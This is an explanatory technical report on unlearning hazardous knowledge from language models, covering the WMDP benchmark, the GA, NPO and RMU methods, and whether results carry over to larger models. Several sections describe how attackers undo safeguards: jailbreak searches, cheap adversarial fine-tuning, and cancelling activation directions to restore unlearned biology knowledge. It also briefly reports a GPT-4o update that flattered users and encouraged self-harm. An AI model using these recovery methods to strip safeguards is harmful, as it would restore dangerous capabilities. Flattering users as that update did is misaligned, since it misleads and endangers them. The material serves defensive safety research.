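# Machine unlearning of hazardous knowledge in small and large language models

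## Hazardous knowledge, unlearning and why model size matters

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first studied it for privacy, because data protection laws let people ask a company to delete their data, which a model may have memorised during training. A newer use concerns hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Most experiments with hazardous knowledge use language models of a few billion parameters or fewer. The models that raise the concern are larger, some of them much larger, and it is far from settled whether the results apply to them.

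### Parameters, training and activations

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters, and nearly all of them are weights. Researchers state a model's size as its number of parameters, with M for million and B for billion, so a 7B model has seven billion parameters.

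In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most of what a model can tell a user about the world comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and it costs far less. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Most unlearning methods are also a form of fine-tuning, and so is the most obvious way to reverse them.

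Activations are the numbers that the units in each layer produce while the model processes a text. They change with every word, whereas the weights stay fixed. Some unlearning methods train on the model's final output, and others train directly on the activations partway through the network.

### Refusal and removal

Developers usually guard against misuse by fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests. This takes fairly few resources but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, and users have repeatedly found wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get it to answer anyway. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning offers deeper protection, since a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has.

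Li and colleagues tested this on Yi-34B, an openly available model with 34 billion parameters. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps. The same search still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. The trial covered only two questions, and they called it qualitative, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. They also conceded that their method, which changes only three layers of the network, perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

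Another option is data filtering, in which the developer removes the unwanted material from the training text before pretraining starts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start over. People can apply unlearning to an existing model even if they had no say in its pretraining.

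Unlearning can remove knowledge that people need for legitimate work, a problem that refusal mostly avoids. Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use. Vaccine researchers need virology, and people who defend computers need to know how attackers break into them. Li and colleagues suggested serving the unlearned model to the general public and the original one to approved users such as security professionals. That deals with access, but Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise a harder problem in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. A model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts that it kept, so erasing a list of dangerous facts may not remove the capability. They therefore consider unlearning most viable for privacy, where the target is a set of identifiable records.

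### Served models and published weights

How much unlearning has to achieve depends on how people access the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and let users send text through a website or a programming interface (API). They can then filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. For example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

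Some providers also let customers fine-tune a served model through the interface, which a customer could use to put hazardous knowledge back. Li and colleagues proposed that the provider run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before the model goes into service. They designed their method for served models and explicitly excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from the threat they meant to address.

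Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and fine-tune it as they like. Casper and colleagues note that the developer can't monitor use centrally, recall the copies or stop users from switching off external filters. When they wrote, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads. Only safeguards in the weights survive publication, so unlearning looks especially attractive for these models, although they are also its hardest test.

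So far, unlearning has mostly failed to withstand fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning (a step being one update of the weights) have consistently been enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning. When other researchers attacked defences whose developers had claimed resistance to fine-tuning, the best held for several hundred steps, though developers often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more. Even resistance to thousands of steps might offer little protection in practice, since Casper and colleagues note that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. In an earlier, small experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned 7B model on cybersecurity text, and its score on cybersecurity questions recovered.

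Developers nevertheless publish weights for good reasons. Outside researchers can study the models, organisations without the money to train their own can adapt them, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind closed ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at less than a year. A safeguard that works only on small models would therefore miss many of the published models that matter.

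### The WMDP benchmark

To tell whether unlearning worked, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that they can share openly, which is awkward, because a list of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself be dangerous. The standard compromise is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants, at a cost of over $200,000. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in three subjects:

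| Subject | Questions | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% |

The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a count of 4,157 because it describes the first release. Li and colleagues presented the later version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, though a few results in their paper, including the fine-tuning experiment on the 7B model, date from the first release and an early version of their method.

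The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and then wrote questions about knowledge an attacker might need at those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The questions are proxies for the dangerous knowledge, covering its precursors, its components and related knowledge, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. In cybersecurity, for instance, a question might cover one part of an attack tool but never a complete, working tool. The team dropped questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more specialists checked the biology and chemistry questions, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls.

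Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release, and tested the chat model Zephyr-7B on them. Its accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, although it comes from one model at one size and does not cover the other two subjects.

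Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing gives 25% on average, and the usual target for unlearning is accuracy near that level. Accuracy well below 25% would suggest that the model still has some knowledge of the right answers, since it would have to avoid them consistently. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a plan. The researchers measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to unlearn it, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

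That kind of damage can also bring a model down to 25% on WMDP, so researchers report a second, general test alongside it. This is usually MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level multiple-choice questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Selective synaptic dampening, an older method that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 50.2%, but it cut MMLU accuracy even more, from 58.1% to 40.7%. Their own method, RMU, reduced biology accuracy to 31.2% and left MMLU accuracy at 57.1%.

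An MMLU average can still hide large losses in a single subject or in conversational ability. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, so the model lost ordinary virology knowledge along with the hazardous kind. SCRUB, another older method, took only seven points off MMLU but reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43, which left it able to answer multiple-choice questions but useless as an assistant.

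### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

An unlearning method usually uses two bodies of text. The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. For biology, Li and colleagues used a forget set of scientific papers that the WMDP question writers had drawn on. They did not train on the WMDP questions themselves, and they hoped that unlearning a sample of a subject would generalise to the rest of it.

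They had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computer science, but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, since similar text risked teaching the model what it had just unlearned. This may well be part of why the model got worse at ordinary virology, because nothing in the retain set distinguished it from the hazardous kind.

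The ideal result of unlearning is the model that the same training procedure would have produced if the forget set had never been in the data. If D is all the training data, F is the forget set and T is the training procedure, the original model is T(D) and the ideal is T(D without F). The goal of unlearning is to turn T(D) into a model that behaves like T(D without F), using a small fraction of the compute that retraining would take. A model of the same size trained without the forget-set material is called a never-trained reference, and it is the standard for judging whether knowledge is really gone.

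This definition is harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. If F is a few thousand biology papers, the rest of D probably contains many of the same facts in textbooks, articles and forum posts, so a model trained without the papers would still learn much of the subject. A useful reference model has to be trained without any material on the subject that the developer can find, which amounts to data filtering. Even that model could be harmful in some situations. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a text containing the answer.

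The other complication is that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and it is hard to imagine a company paying that again just to have something to compare with. The best test of removal, comparison with a model trained without the hazardous text, is therefore affordable mainly for small models, which cause the least worry. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered text, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They describe unlearning after pretraining as quick to undo and filtering as more resistant, and their headline result is for a model with 1B parameters.

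### From small models to large ones

Researchers also choose and adjust their methods on small models. Li and colleagues tested three rival methods on Zephyr-7B, found that they did poorly, and did not try them on the two larger models in the study. This was a sensible way to save computing time, but it means that methods were ruled out at 34B because of results on a 7B model. RMU needed new settings for each model. One constant, which controls how strongly the method changes the activations, was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B. The gap cannot be attributed to size alone, because the two models come from different developers and differ in other ways, but it does show that a setting that works on one model may be badly wrong for another.

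A model's size may make unlearning harder in some ways and easier in others. Larger models usually have more hazardous knowledge to remove. Before unlearning, Yi-34B answered 75.3% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 63.7% for Zephyr-7B. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could make lost knowledge easier to restore. However, a larger network might have room to keep hazardous and harmless knowledge further apart, so that a method could remove the hazardous knowledge with less damage to the harmless knowledge.

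Whether success in small models carries over to large ones involves separate questions, and a method could do well on one and badly on another. One is whether WMDP accuracy after unlearning falls to about 25% in a large model, as it does in a small one, with MMLU accuracy intact. Another is how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the knowledge back, and whether that amount shrinks or grows with model size.

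A score of 25% after unlearning is compatible with either removal or suppression. In suppression, the model no longer shows the knowledge, but it can still be recovered easily from the weights. The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge is better evidence, but it has to be compared with what a model of the same size needs to learn the material for the first time. If a 70B model regains its biology after half as much fine-tuning as a 7B model, the unlearning may have been shallower, or the larger model may learn any subject faster, including one it has never seen.

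## How the main unlearning methods work

### A forget loss and a retain loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from what the developer wants. At each step, an algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. In pretraining, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text that came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

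Most unlearning methods keep this procedure and use a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The forget loss goes down as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss goes up as the model gets worse at the retain set or drifts from its original behaviour there. The retain weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) gives two common choices for the retain loss: the ordinary −log p on retain-set text, and a penalty for predictions that differ from the original model's. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

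A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability p of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long passage can have a tiny p even if it is well known. When a forget set contains questions and answers, p is the probability of the answer given the question. Other forget sets, like the biology papers that Li and colleagues used, are plain documents.

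### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent (GA) flips the sign of the pretraining loss. Its forget loss is log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the forget-set text, so lowering the loss makes that text less likely. This is meant to roughly reverse the training that put the text into the model.

The problem with GA is that its loss, log p, has no lower bound. Ordinary training can't push its loss below zero, because p can't exceed 1. Under GA, the loss is −2.3 when p is 0.1, −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −13.8 when p is one in a million. Every tenfold cut in p lowers the loss by another 2.3, however small p already is.

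The updates to the weights don't shrink during GA either. In a simple classifier that turns scores into probabilities, the gradient of log p with respect to the correct answer's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Ordinary training slows down by itself because the gradient shrinks as p climbs towards 1. GA pushes p towards 0 instead, so the gradient grows until it is close to 1 and stays there. The weights therefore keep changing at a steady rate long after the model has stopped producing the text. Since the model uses many of the same weights for grammar and unrelated facts, it loses those too.

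Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. They studied it with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. Since no real text mentions these authors, the researchers could make a comparison model with little compute by repeating the fine-tuning without the ones to be forgotten. With GA alone, the unlearned model briefly became more like the comparison model and then much less like it. Its general ability quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. When the task was to forget just two authors, the unlearned model was closest to the comparison model at the sixth update. Stopping early helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would tell a developer when to stop.

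GA also doesn't specify what the model should output instead. Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that the probability of a text can fall because the model switches to a few alternatives, spreads probability over many, or gets worse at prediction in general. For example, when Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) asked an unlearned 8B model for the capital of France in *The Silence of the Facts*, it answered "LaBaguette". One alternative is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to forget-set questions, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to give the same answer to common-sense questions.

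Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to GA:

L = log p(forget text) − λ · log p(retain text)

If an update makes the retain text less likely, the second term rises, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. This limits the damage but usually makes forgetting less complete. When Borisiuk and colleagues removed obscure facts from Gemma 7B, the model scored 0.50 on the retain set before unlearning, 0.47 after gradient difference and 0.40 after GA, but it forgot less of the target material with gradient difference than with GA.

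However, the combined loss still has no lower bound, because the forget term can decrease indefinitely. In the two-author test, GA with a retain loss also peaked at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. The retain term responds only to damage that shows up on retain-set text, so it can miss damage to the many abilities that text doesn't exercise.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), like GA, makes the forget-set text less likely, but its loss has a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation, a common way to fine-tune assistants on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget-set text as the rejected ones.

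Let r be the text's probability now divided by its probability under the original model. For each forget-set text, the loss is:

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. At the start, r is 1 and the loss is (2/β) · log 2. As r approaches zero, so does the loss, which can't go below zero.

Differentiating the loss shows how hard it pushes. Since r^β equals e^(β · log r), the derivative of log(1 + r^β) with respect to log r is β · r^β/(1 + r^β). Multiplying by 2/β gives:

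w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

The original model doesn't change, so log r changes by the same amount as log p, which is GA's loss. NPO's gradient on each text is therefore GA's gradient multiplied by w. With β = 1, w starts at 2 · 1/(1 + 1) = 1, so NPO's gradient equals GA's. Once the text's probability has fallen tenfold, w is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

| r | Change in GA loss | NPO loss, β = 1 | NPO weight, β = 1 | NPO weight, β = 0.1 |
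| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

The last column shows how much β matters. With β at 0.1, NPO's update is still two-thirds as strong as GA's after the text has become a thousand times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into GA, so setting β very low brings back GA's problem.

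NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. When r is small, w is close to 2r^β, so the push shrinks as the probability falls. If β is 1 and everything else stays equal, each further tenfold fall in probability takes about ten times as many updates as the one before, whereas under GA it takes the same number every time. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a very simple model, when the forget examples have little in common. After t updates, the distance the weights have moved is proportional to t under GA but grows like log t under NPO. The proof doesn't cover language models, but in their tests on the 7B model, NPO levelled off whereas GA collapsed.

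They also found that the retain loss can help with forgetting. When they had the 7B model forget 10% of the TOFU authors, raising λ from 0 to 2 made the unlearned model more like the comparison model on the forgotten authors and preserved more of its general ability. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it. Raising λ from 2 to 5 made the match worse, perhaps because the retain loss began to outweigh the forget loss.

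### SimNPO

NPO's ratio r covers the whole text, so its weight w fades faster on long texts. When a text becomes ten times less likely, w drops to 0.18 (with β = 1), whatever the text's length. In a 10-token answer, that means each token has lost about 21% of its probability on average, but in a 200-token passage the average loss is only about 1%. NPO could therefore lose most of its effect on a long document while the model can still predict nearly every word of it.

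The comparison with the original model causes a different problem, because every text starts with r = 1 and gets the same initial weight, whether the model had memorized it or barely learned it. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls NPO's dependence on the original model "reference model bias" and argues that it makes unlearning less effective.

Their variant, SimNPO, drops the original model from the forget loss and averages over the length of the text. If q is the typical probability of a token (the geometric mean over the text), the loss can take the same form as before:

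L_SimNPO = (2/β) · log(1 + e^γ · q^β)

The corresponding weight is 2e^γ · q^β/(1 + e^γ · q^β). With β = 1 and γ = 0, a text whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95, and one at 0.1 gets 0.18. The weight now depends on the probability the model currently gives the text's tokens, and it stays high until the individual tokens become unlikely. Raising the constant γ keeps it high for longer. SimNPO also divides the gradient by the length of the text, so a long document doesn't dominate just because it has more tokens.

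Researchers use the name SimNPO for different total losses. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) uses it without a retain loss, while Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, combine it with ordinary training on a retain set. Damage to general ability under SimNPO is therefore hard to compare between studies without checking which version the researchers ran.

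### RMU

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a model using the activations at a layer ℓ partway through the network, chosen by the developer, rather than the final output. The activations at each token form a vector, which has a length and a direction. RMU tries to replace the vectors for hazardous text with a single meaningless one and leave the vectors for other text unchanged.

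Write h(t) for the activation at token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) for the activation in the original model. The two terms are:

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c · u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The double bars with the square denote squared distance, so neither term can fall below zero. The direction u is an arrow of length 1 that the developer draws at random before training and keeps fixed, and c sets the length of the target arrow. Unlike GA, RMU has a definite target, so training does not push the activations further once they reach it.

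Li and colleagues first steered the activations towards those of a model acting as a novice in the subject. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations longer and that their direction hardly mattered, so they switched to a random direction. On Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text grew sharply in length after about 200 updates, while those on ordinary biology and computer science text stayed roughly the same length.

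RMU measures the loss at layer ℓ and changes weights only in that layer and the two before it. In those layers, Li and colleagues changed only the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, because they believe models store knowledge there. Editing three layers takes much less memory than training the whole network, which made it easier to run the method on larger models. They alternated between an update on biology and an update on cybersecurity to unlearn both subjects.

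The layers after ℓ keep their original weights, but their input on hazardous text changes. Normally the activation at each token carries information about the word, its context and the subject, which the later layers use to predict the next token. After successful unlearning, they receive almost the same vector, c · u, for every token of a hazardous passage. This vector is longer than the activations they were trained on and points in a direction with no useful meaning, so their output has little to do with the question.

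In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if the activation is c · u plus a small random error, the scores for the next token should be partly random and the model should be less confident in its choice. They checked this on Zephyr-7B with 3,260 WMDP questions. After RMU, the top score at each step tended to be lower than in the original model, which fits RMU models' wrong and nonsensical answers.

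The same reasoning probably explains why the automated jailbreak search failed on the unlearned Yi-34B. The search looks for small changes to the prompt that make the harmful answer more likely. If layer ℓ produces nearly the same activation whatever the prompt, small changes have almost no effect on the output, and the search has no signal to guide it. The failed search is therefore weak evidence about what the later layers still contain, since it may never have given them a usable input.

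### Settings that depend on the model

RMU's scaling factor c isn't the only setting that has to change with the model. Li and colleagues also searched for the best layer in each of their models, starting from the third layer and going to the last, and tuned the retain weight. Besides Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B they used Mixtral-8x7B, which contains eight sets of expert sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. They settled on these values:

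| Model | Layer ℓ | Scaling factor c | Retain weight λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |

Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and Mixtral comes from the same developer as Mistral. Even so, c was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Mixtral at the same layer. The retain weight doesn't follow size in any obvious way either, since the two larger models have the highest and lowest values. Three models are too few to give a rule for choosing the settings for another model.

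The retain weight also depends on the method and the amount to forget. RMU's weights run into the hundreds or thousands because its terms are squared distances between activations, so the same values can't be used for NPO. For NPO, Zhang and colleagues set the retain weight λ to 5 when the model had to forget half of the TOFU authors and to 12 when it had to forget 90%.

The learning rate and the number of updates determine how far the weights move. These settings matter most for GA because its loss has no built-in stopping point. In an experiment on a small artificial classifier, Zhang and colleagues had to choose GA's learning rate specifically to keep training stable for 2,000 updates. Developers usually fix the number of updates in advance, or save several versions of the model during training and test them all afterwards, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Di Gennaro and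 colleagues propose a method that checks during training whether the original next token still scores clearly higher than its closest alternatives, and stops when this is no longer true in enough places.

Settings may not transfer even between models of similar size. Borisiuk and colleagues used GA to remove well-known facts from two models. Llama-3.1-8B lost much of what it should have kept, while Gemma 7B kept almost everything, including most of the facts it was supposed to forget. They attributed Gemma's resistance to its architecture or pretraining. A poor result on a new model may therefore reflect the settings more than the method, and researchers who compare model sizes have to retune at each size to rule this out.

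### When a fixed c is too small

Dang and colleagues studied RMU's scaling factor, c, most closely. They kept it at 6.5, the value for Zephyr-7B, and varied the target layer. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 and largely failed in layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activations on hazardous text were initially shorter than 6.5, and training stretched them towards the target. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length barely changed during training, and the forget loss never settled.

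Some arithmetic with made-up lengths helps to show why. The squared distance in the forget term expands to:

‖h‖² − 2c(h · u) + c²

Only the middle part depends on the activation's direction. If the activation has length 4 and c is 6.5, the first part is 16 and the middle part can reach 52, so turning the activation towards u lowers the loss a great deal. If the activation has length 40, the first part is 1,600 and the middle part can reach only 520, so most of the loss comes from the activation being too long. RMU is supposed to work by lengthening activations, but matching the target here would shrink them to about a sixth of their length.

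Dang and colleagues also found that the same random noise, added to the activations of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, had less effect in later layers. This is another reason a late target layer may need a larger c. But using a very large c for every target layer isn't a solution, because it seriously reduced accuracy on MMLU as well as lowering it further on WMDP.

Their answer, adaptive RMU, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, sets the target length from the activation itself. It replaces c · u with:

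m · ‖h₀‖ · u

Here ‖h₀‖ is the length of the activation on that forget-set text in the original model, and m is a multiplier. The original model stays frozen, as the formula in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) shows, so the target doesn't change as training lengthens the activations. Dang and colleagues tried multipliers of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5, which makes the target five times as long as the original activation.

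This made unlearning work in most layers of Zephyr-7B, including later ones where the fixed c had failed. At layer 7, where ordinary RMU already worked, the adaptive version lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 28.8% to 23.7%, while MMLU accuracy fell by just under two points. Developers also no longer have to search for a new c at every layer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses both RMU and adaptive RMU as baselines.

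Adaptive RMU should help when moving to a larger model, because it adjusts automatically if the new model has longer activations. But Dang and colleagues didn't check this, since they tested it only on models between 6B and 8B parameters. They also acknowledge choosing the multiplier by hand, and the developer still has to pick the layer, the retain weight and the learning rate.

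## The difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it

An accuracy of about 25% after unlearning doesn't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. In 2024, three research groups tried to recover the knowledge from unlearned models of up to 8B parameters and mostly succeeded.

### Definitions

Suppression and removal differ in what happens when someone tries to recover the knowledge. Let U be the unlearned model and N a reference model that was never trained on the subject. Let R be a recovery procedure, such as a set amount of fine-tuning on a particular text, and let s(R, U) be U's score on the subject after R. R can also be "none", which means testing the model as it is.

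- Removal: for every R, s(R, U) is no higher than s(R, N), apart from random variation.
- Suppression: s(none, U) is low, but for some cheap R, s(R, U) is well above s(R, N).

Both models must be fine-tuned in the same way because fine-tuning can also add knowledge. Suppose it raises U's score from 26% to 60%. If N's score rises from 26% to 58%, both models probably learned the subject from the fine-tuning text. If N only reaches 30%, most of U's gain came from knowledge already in its weights.

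One successful recovery is enough to show that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Failed attempts can only make removal more plausible, because removal means that no procedure could recover the knowledge, including procedures nobody has invented yet. In an intermediate case, the knowledge is no longer easy to recover, but recovering it is still easier than learning it from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls something similar "representation-level attenuation", meaning that unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it.

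Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without a reference model. They ask whether the weights would be different if the fact were different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the training data would have contained 1949, and so would the original model. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the model had learned. If W is the weights after unlearning and Y is the correct answer, the condition is:

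I(W; Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition only works for facts that are practically impossible to guess. A never-trained reference works better for guessable facts, since N can guess them too. But the mutual-information condition is stricter in one way, because it counts information in the weights even if no practical procedure could extract it.

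### Hard cases

Developers can train a model to give wrong answers, which may push its accuracy well below the 25% expected from guessing. On the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is about 1.2 percentage points, so a model's score of 20% would be a strong sign that it still has the knowledge, unless it just favours a letter that is rarely correct. But a model that still has the knowledge could also be choosing at random, and it would then score about the same as a model without the knowledge. In either case, the knowledge counts as suppressed if the answers are easy to recover. Deeb and Roger tested a method of this sort by training a model on statements of each wrong option, and later fine-tuning recovered most of the right answers.

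A collapsed model also scores about 25%. Its MMLU accuracy shows the collapse but not whether the target knowledge is gone. That knowledge can remain in the weights even when unlearning ruins the model. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, fine-tuning still restored much of the model's knowledge of when historical events took place.

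If a model fails a multiple-choice question but completes the same fact in running text, it still has the knowledge, which has only been suppressed, and fairly shallowly. A model can also choose the correct letter but write useless prose about the same fact. In principle, tests should cover every format in which someone might use the knowledge, but in practice researchers can test only a few.

The hardest case is a model that can work out a forgotten fact from others it kept. If N can work it out equally well, the fact counts as removed under the definition, even though the model can still produce it. This is a concern for weapons-related knowledge, and it grows as models get better at reasoning. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes two goals. Data-level unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen particular documents, whereas knowledge-level unlearning also targets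 whatever someone could derive from them. Privacy mostly requires data-level unlearning, while safety mostly requires knowledge-level unlearning.

The reference model N can also contain the knowledge that U is supposed to lose. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may have learned a fact from records nobody has identified. If N was trained on those records too, U can match N without having lost any knowledge.

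### Changing the questions

The easiest check is to ask for the same knowledge in another form. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a model this way after its developers had tried to make it forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning appeared successful on the developers' measure, which scored how familiar the model seemed with the books. But the gap between the original and unlearned models was smaller on trivia questions, and across the tests the researchers could consistently extract above-baseline amounts of knowledge.

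If knowledge reappears when a model is tested in a new format, the first test overstated the forgetting, but failing to find it is only weak evidence of removal because another format might still reveal it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success and doesn't capture what the model does when it writes freely. Deeb and Roger avoided part of the problem by unlearning from plain statements and testing with multiple-choice questions, so a model couldn't appear to have forgotten merely by failing at the format used for unlearning.

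### Reading the activations

Researchers can also look for the answer in the activations. They train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the activations at one layer. If the probe does better on U than on N, U still computes something about the forgotten subject, even if its outputs don't show it. Researchers need the comparison with N because a probe can pick up clues from the wording of the questions.

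*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats the decoder, which turns activations into words, separately from the rest of the network. It explains that changing the decoder can make the output reveal almost nothing about an answer without changing how much information the activations contain. A method that works mainly on the decoder would therefore pass a test that asks the model questions but fail one that probes its activations.

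RMU shows the opposite pattern. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined the RMU developers' published version of Zephyr-7B. They used the logit lens, which is similar to a probe but needs no training because it applies the model's own decoder to activations at earlier layers. In the original model, correct answers to the biology questions became readable at layer 19, and the best layer gave 66.2% accuracy. After RMU, the best layer gave only 31.8%, so judging by the activations, the knowledge was nearly gone.

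Probes failed to find hazardous knowledge in a model after representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), but researchers then restored it with very little fine-tuning, so it had not been removed. Activations depend on both the weights and the input, and after RMU the later layers keep their original weights but no longer get a usable input on hazardous text. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence of removal, especially for a method that works by scrambling activations.

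Łucki and colleagues also changed the activations while the model ran. They compared the original and unlearned models to find a direction in each layer's activations that was linked to unlearning, then cancelled it. The RMU model's biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, about the same as the original's 64.4%. They didn't change the weights, so the knowledge was very likely still in them. The same procedure raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO from 29.5% to only 45.1%.

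### Fine-tuning on other text

A relearning test that fine-tunes a model on the forget set is hard to interpret, because the text may contain the answers. Łucki and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning three versions of Zephyr-7B on text without the answers. The third version had only refusal training, by direct preference optimisation, so they could compare unlearning with an ordinary safeguard. They scored each model by the option to which it assigned the highest probability, so that refusals wouldn't hide any remaining knowledge.

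| Version of Zephyr-7B | Biology accuracy before fine-tuning | After 10 retain-set examples | After 5 forget-set examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

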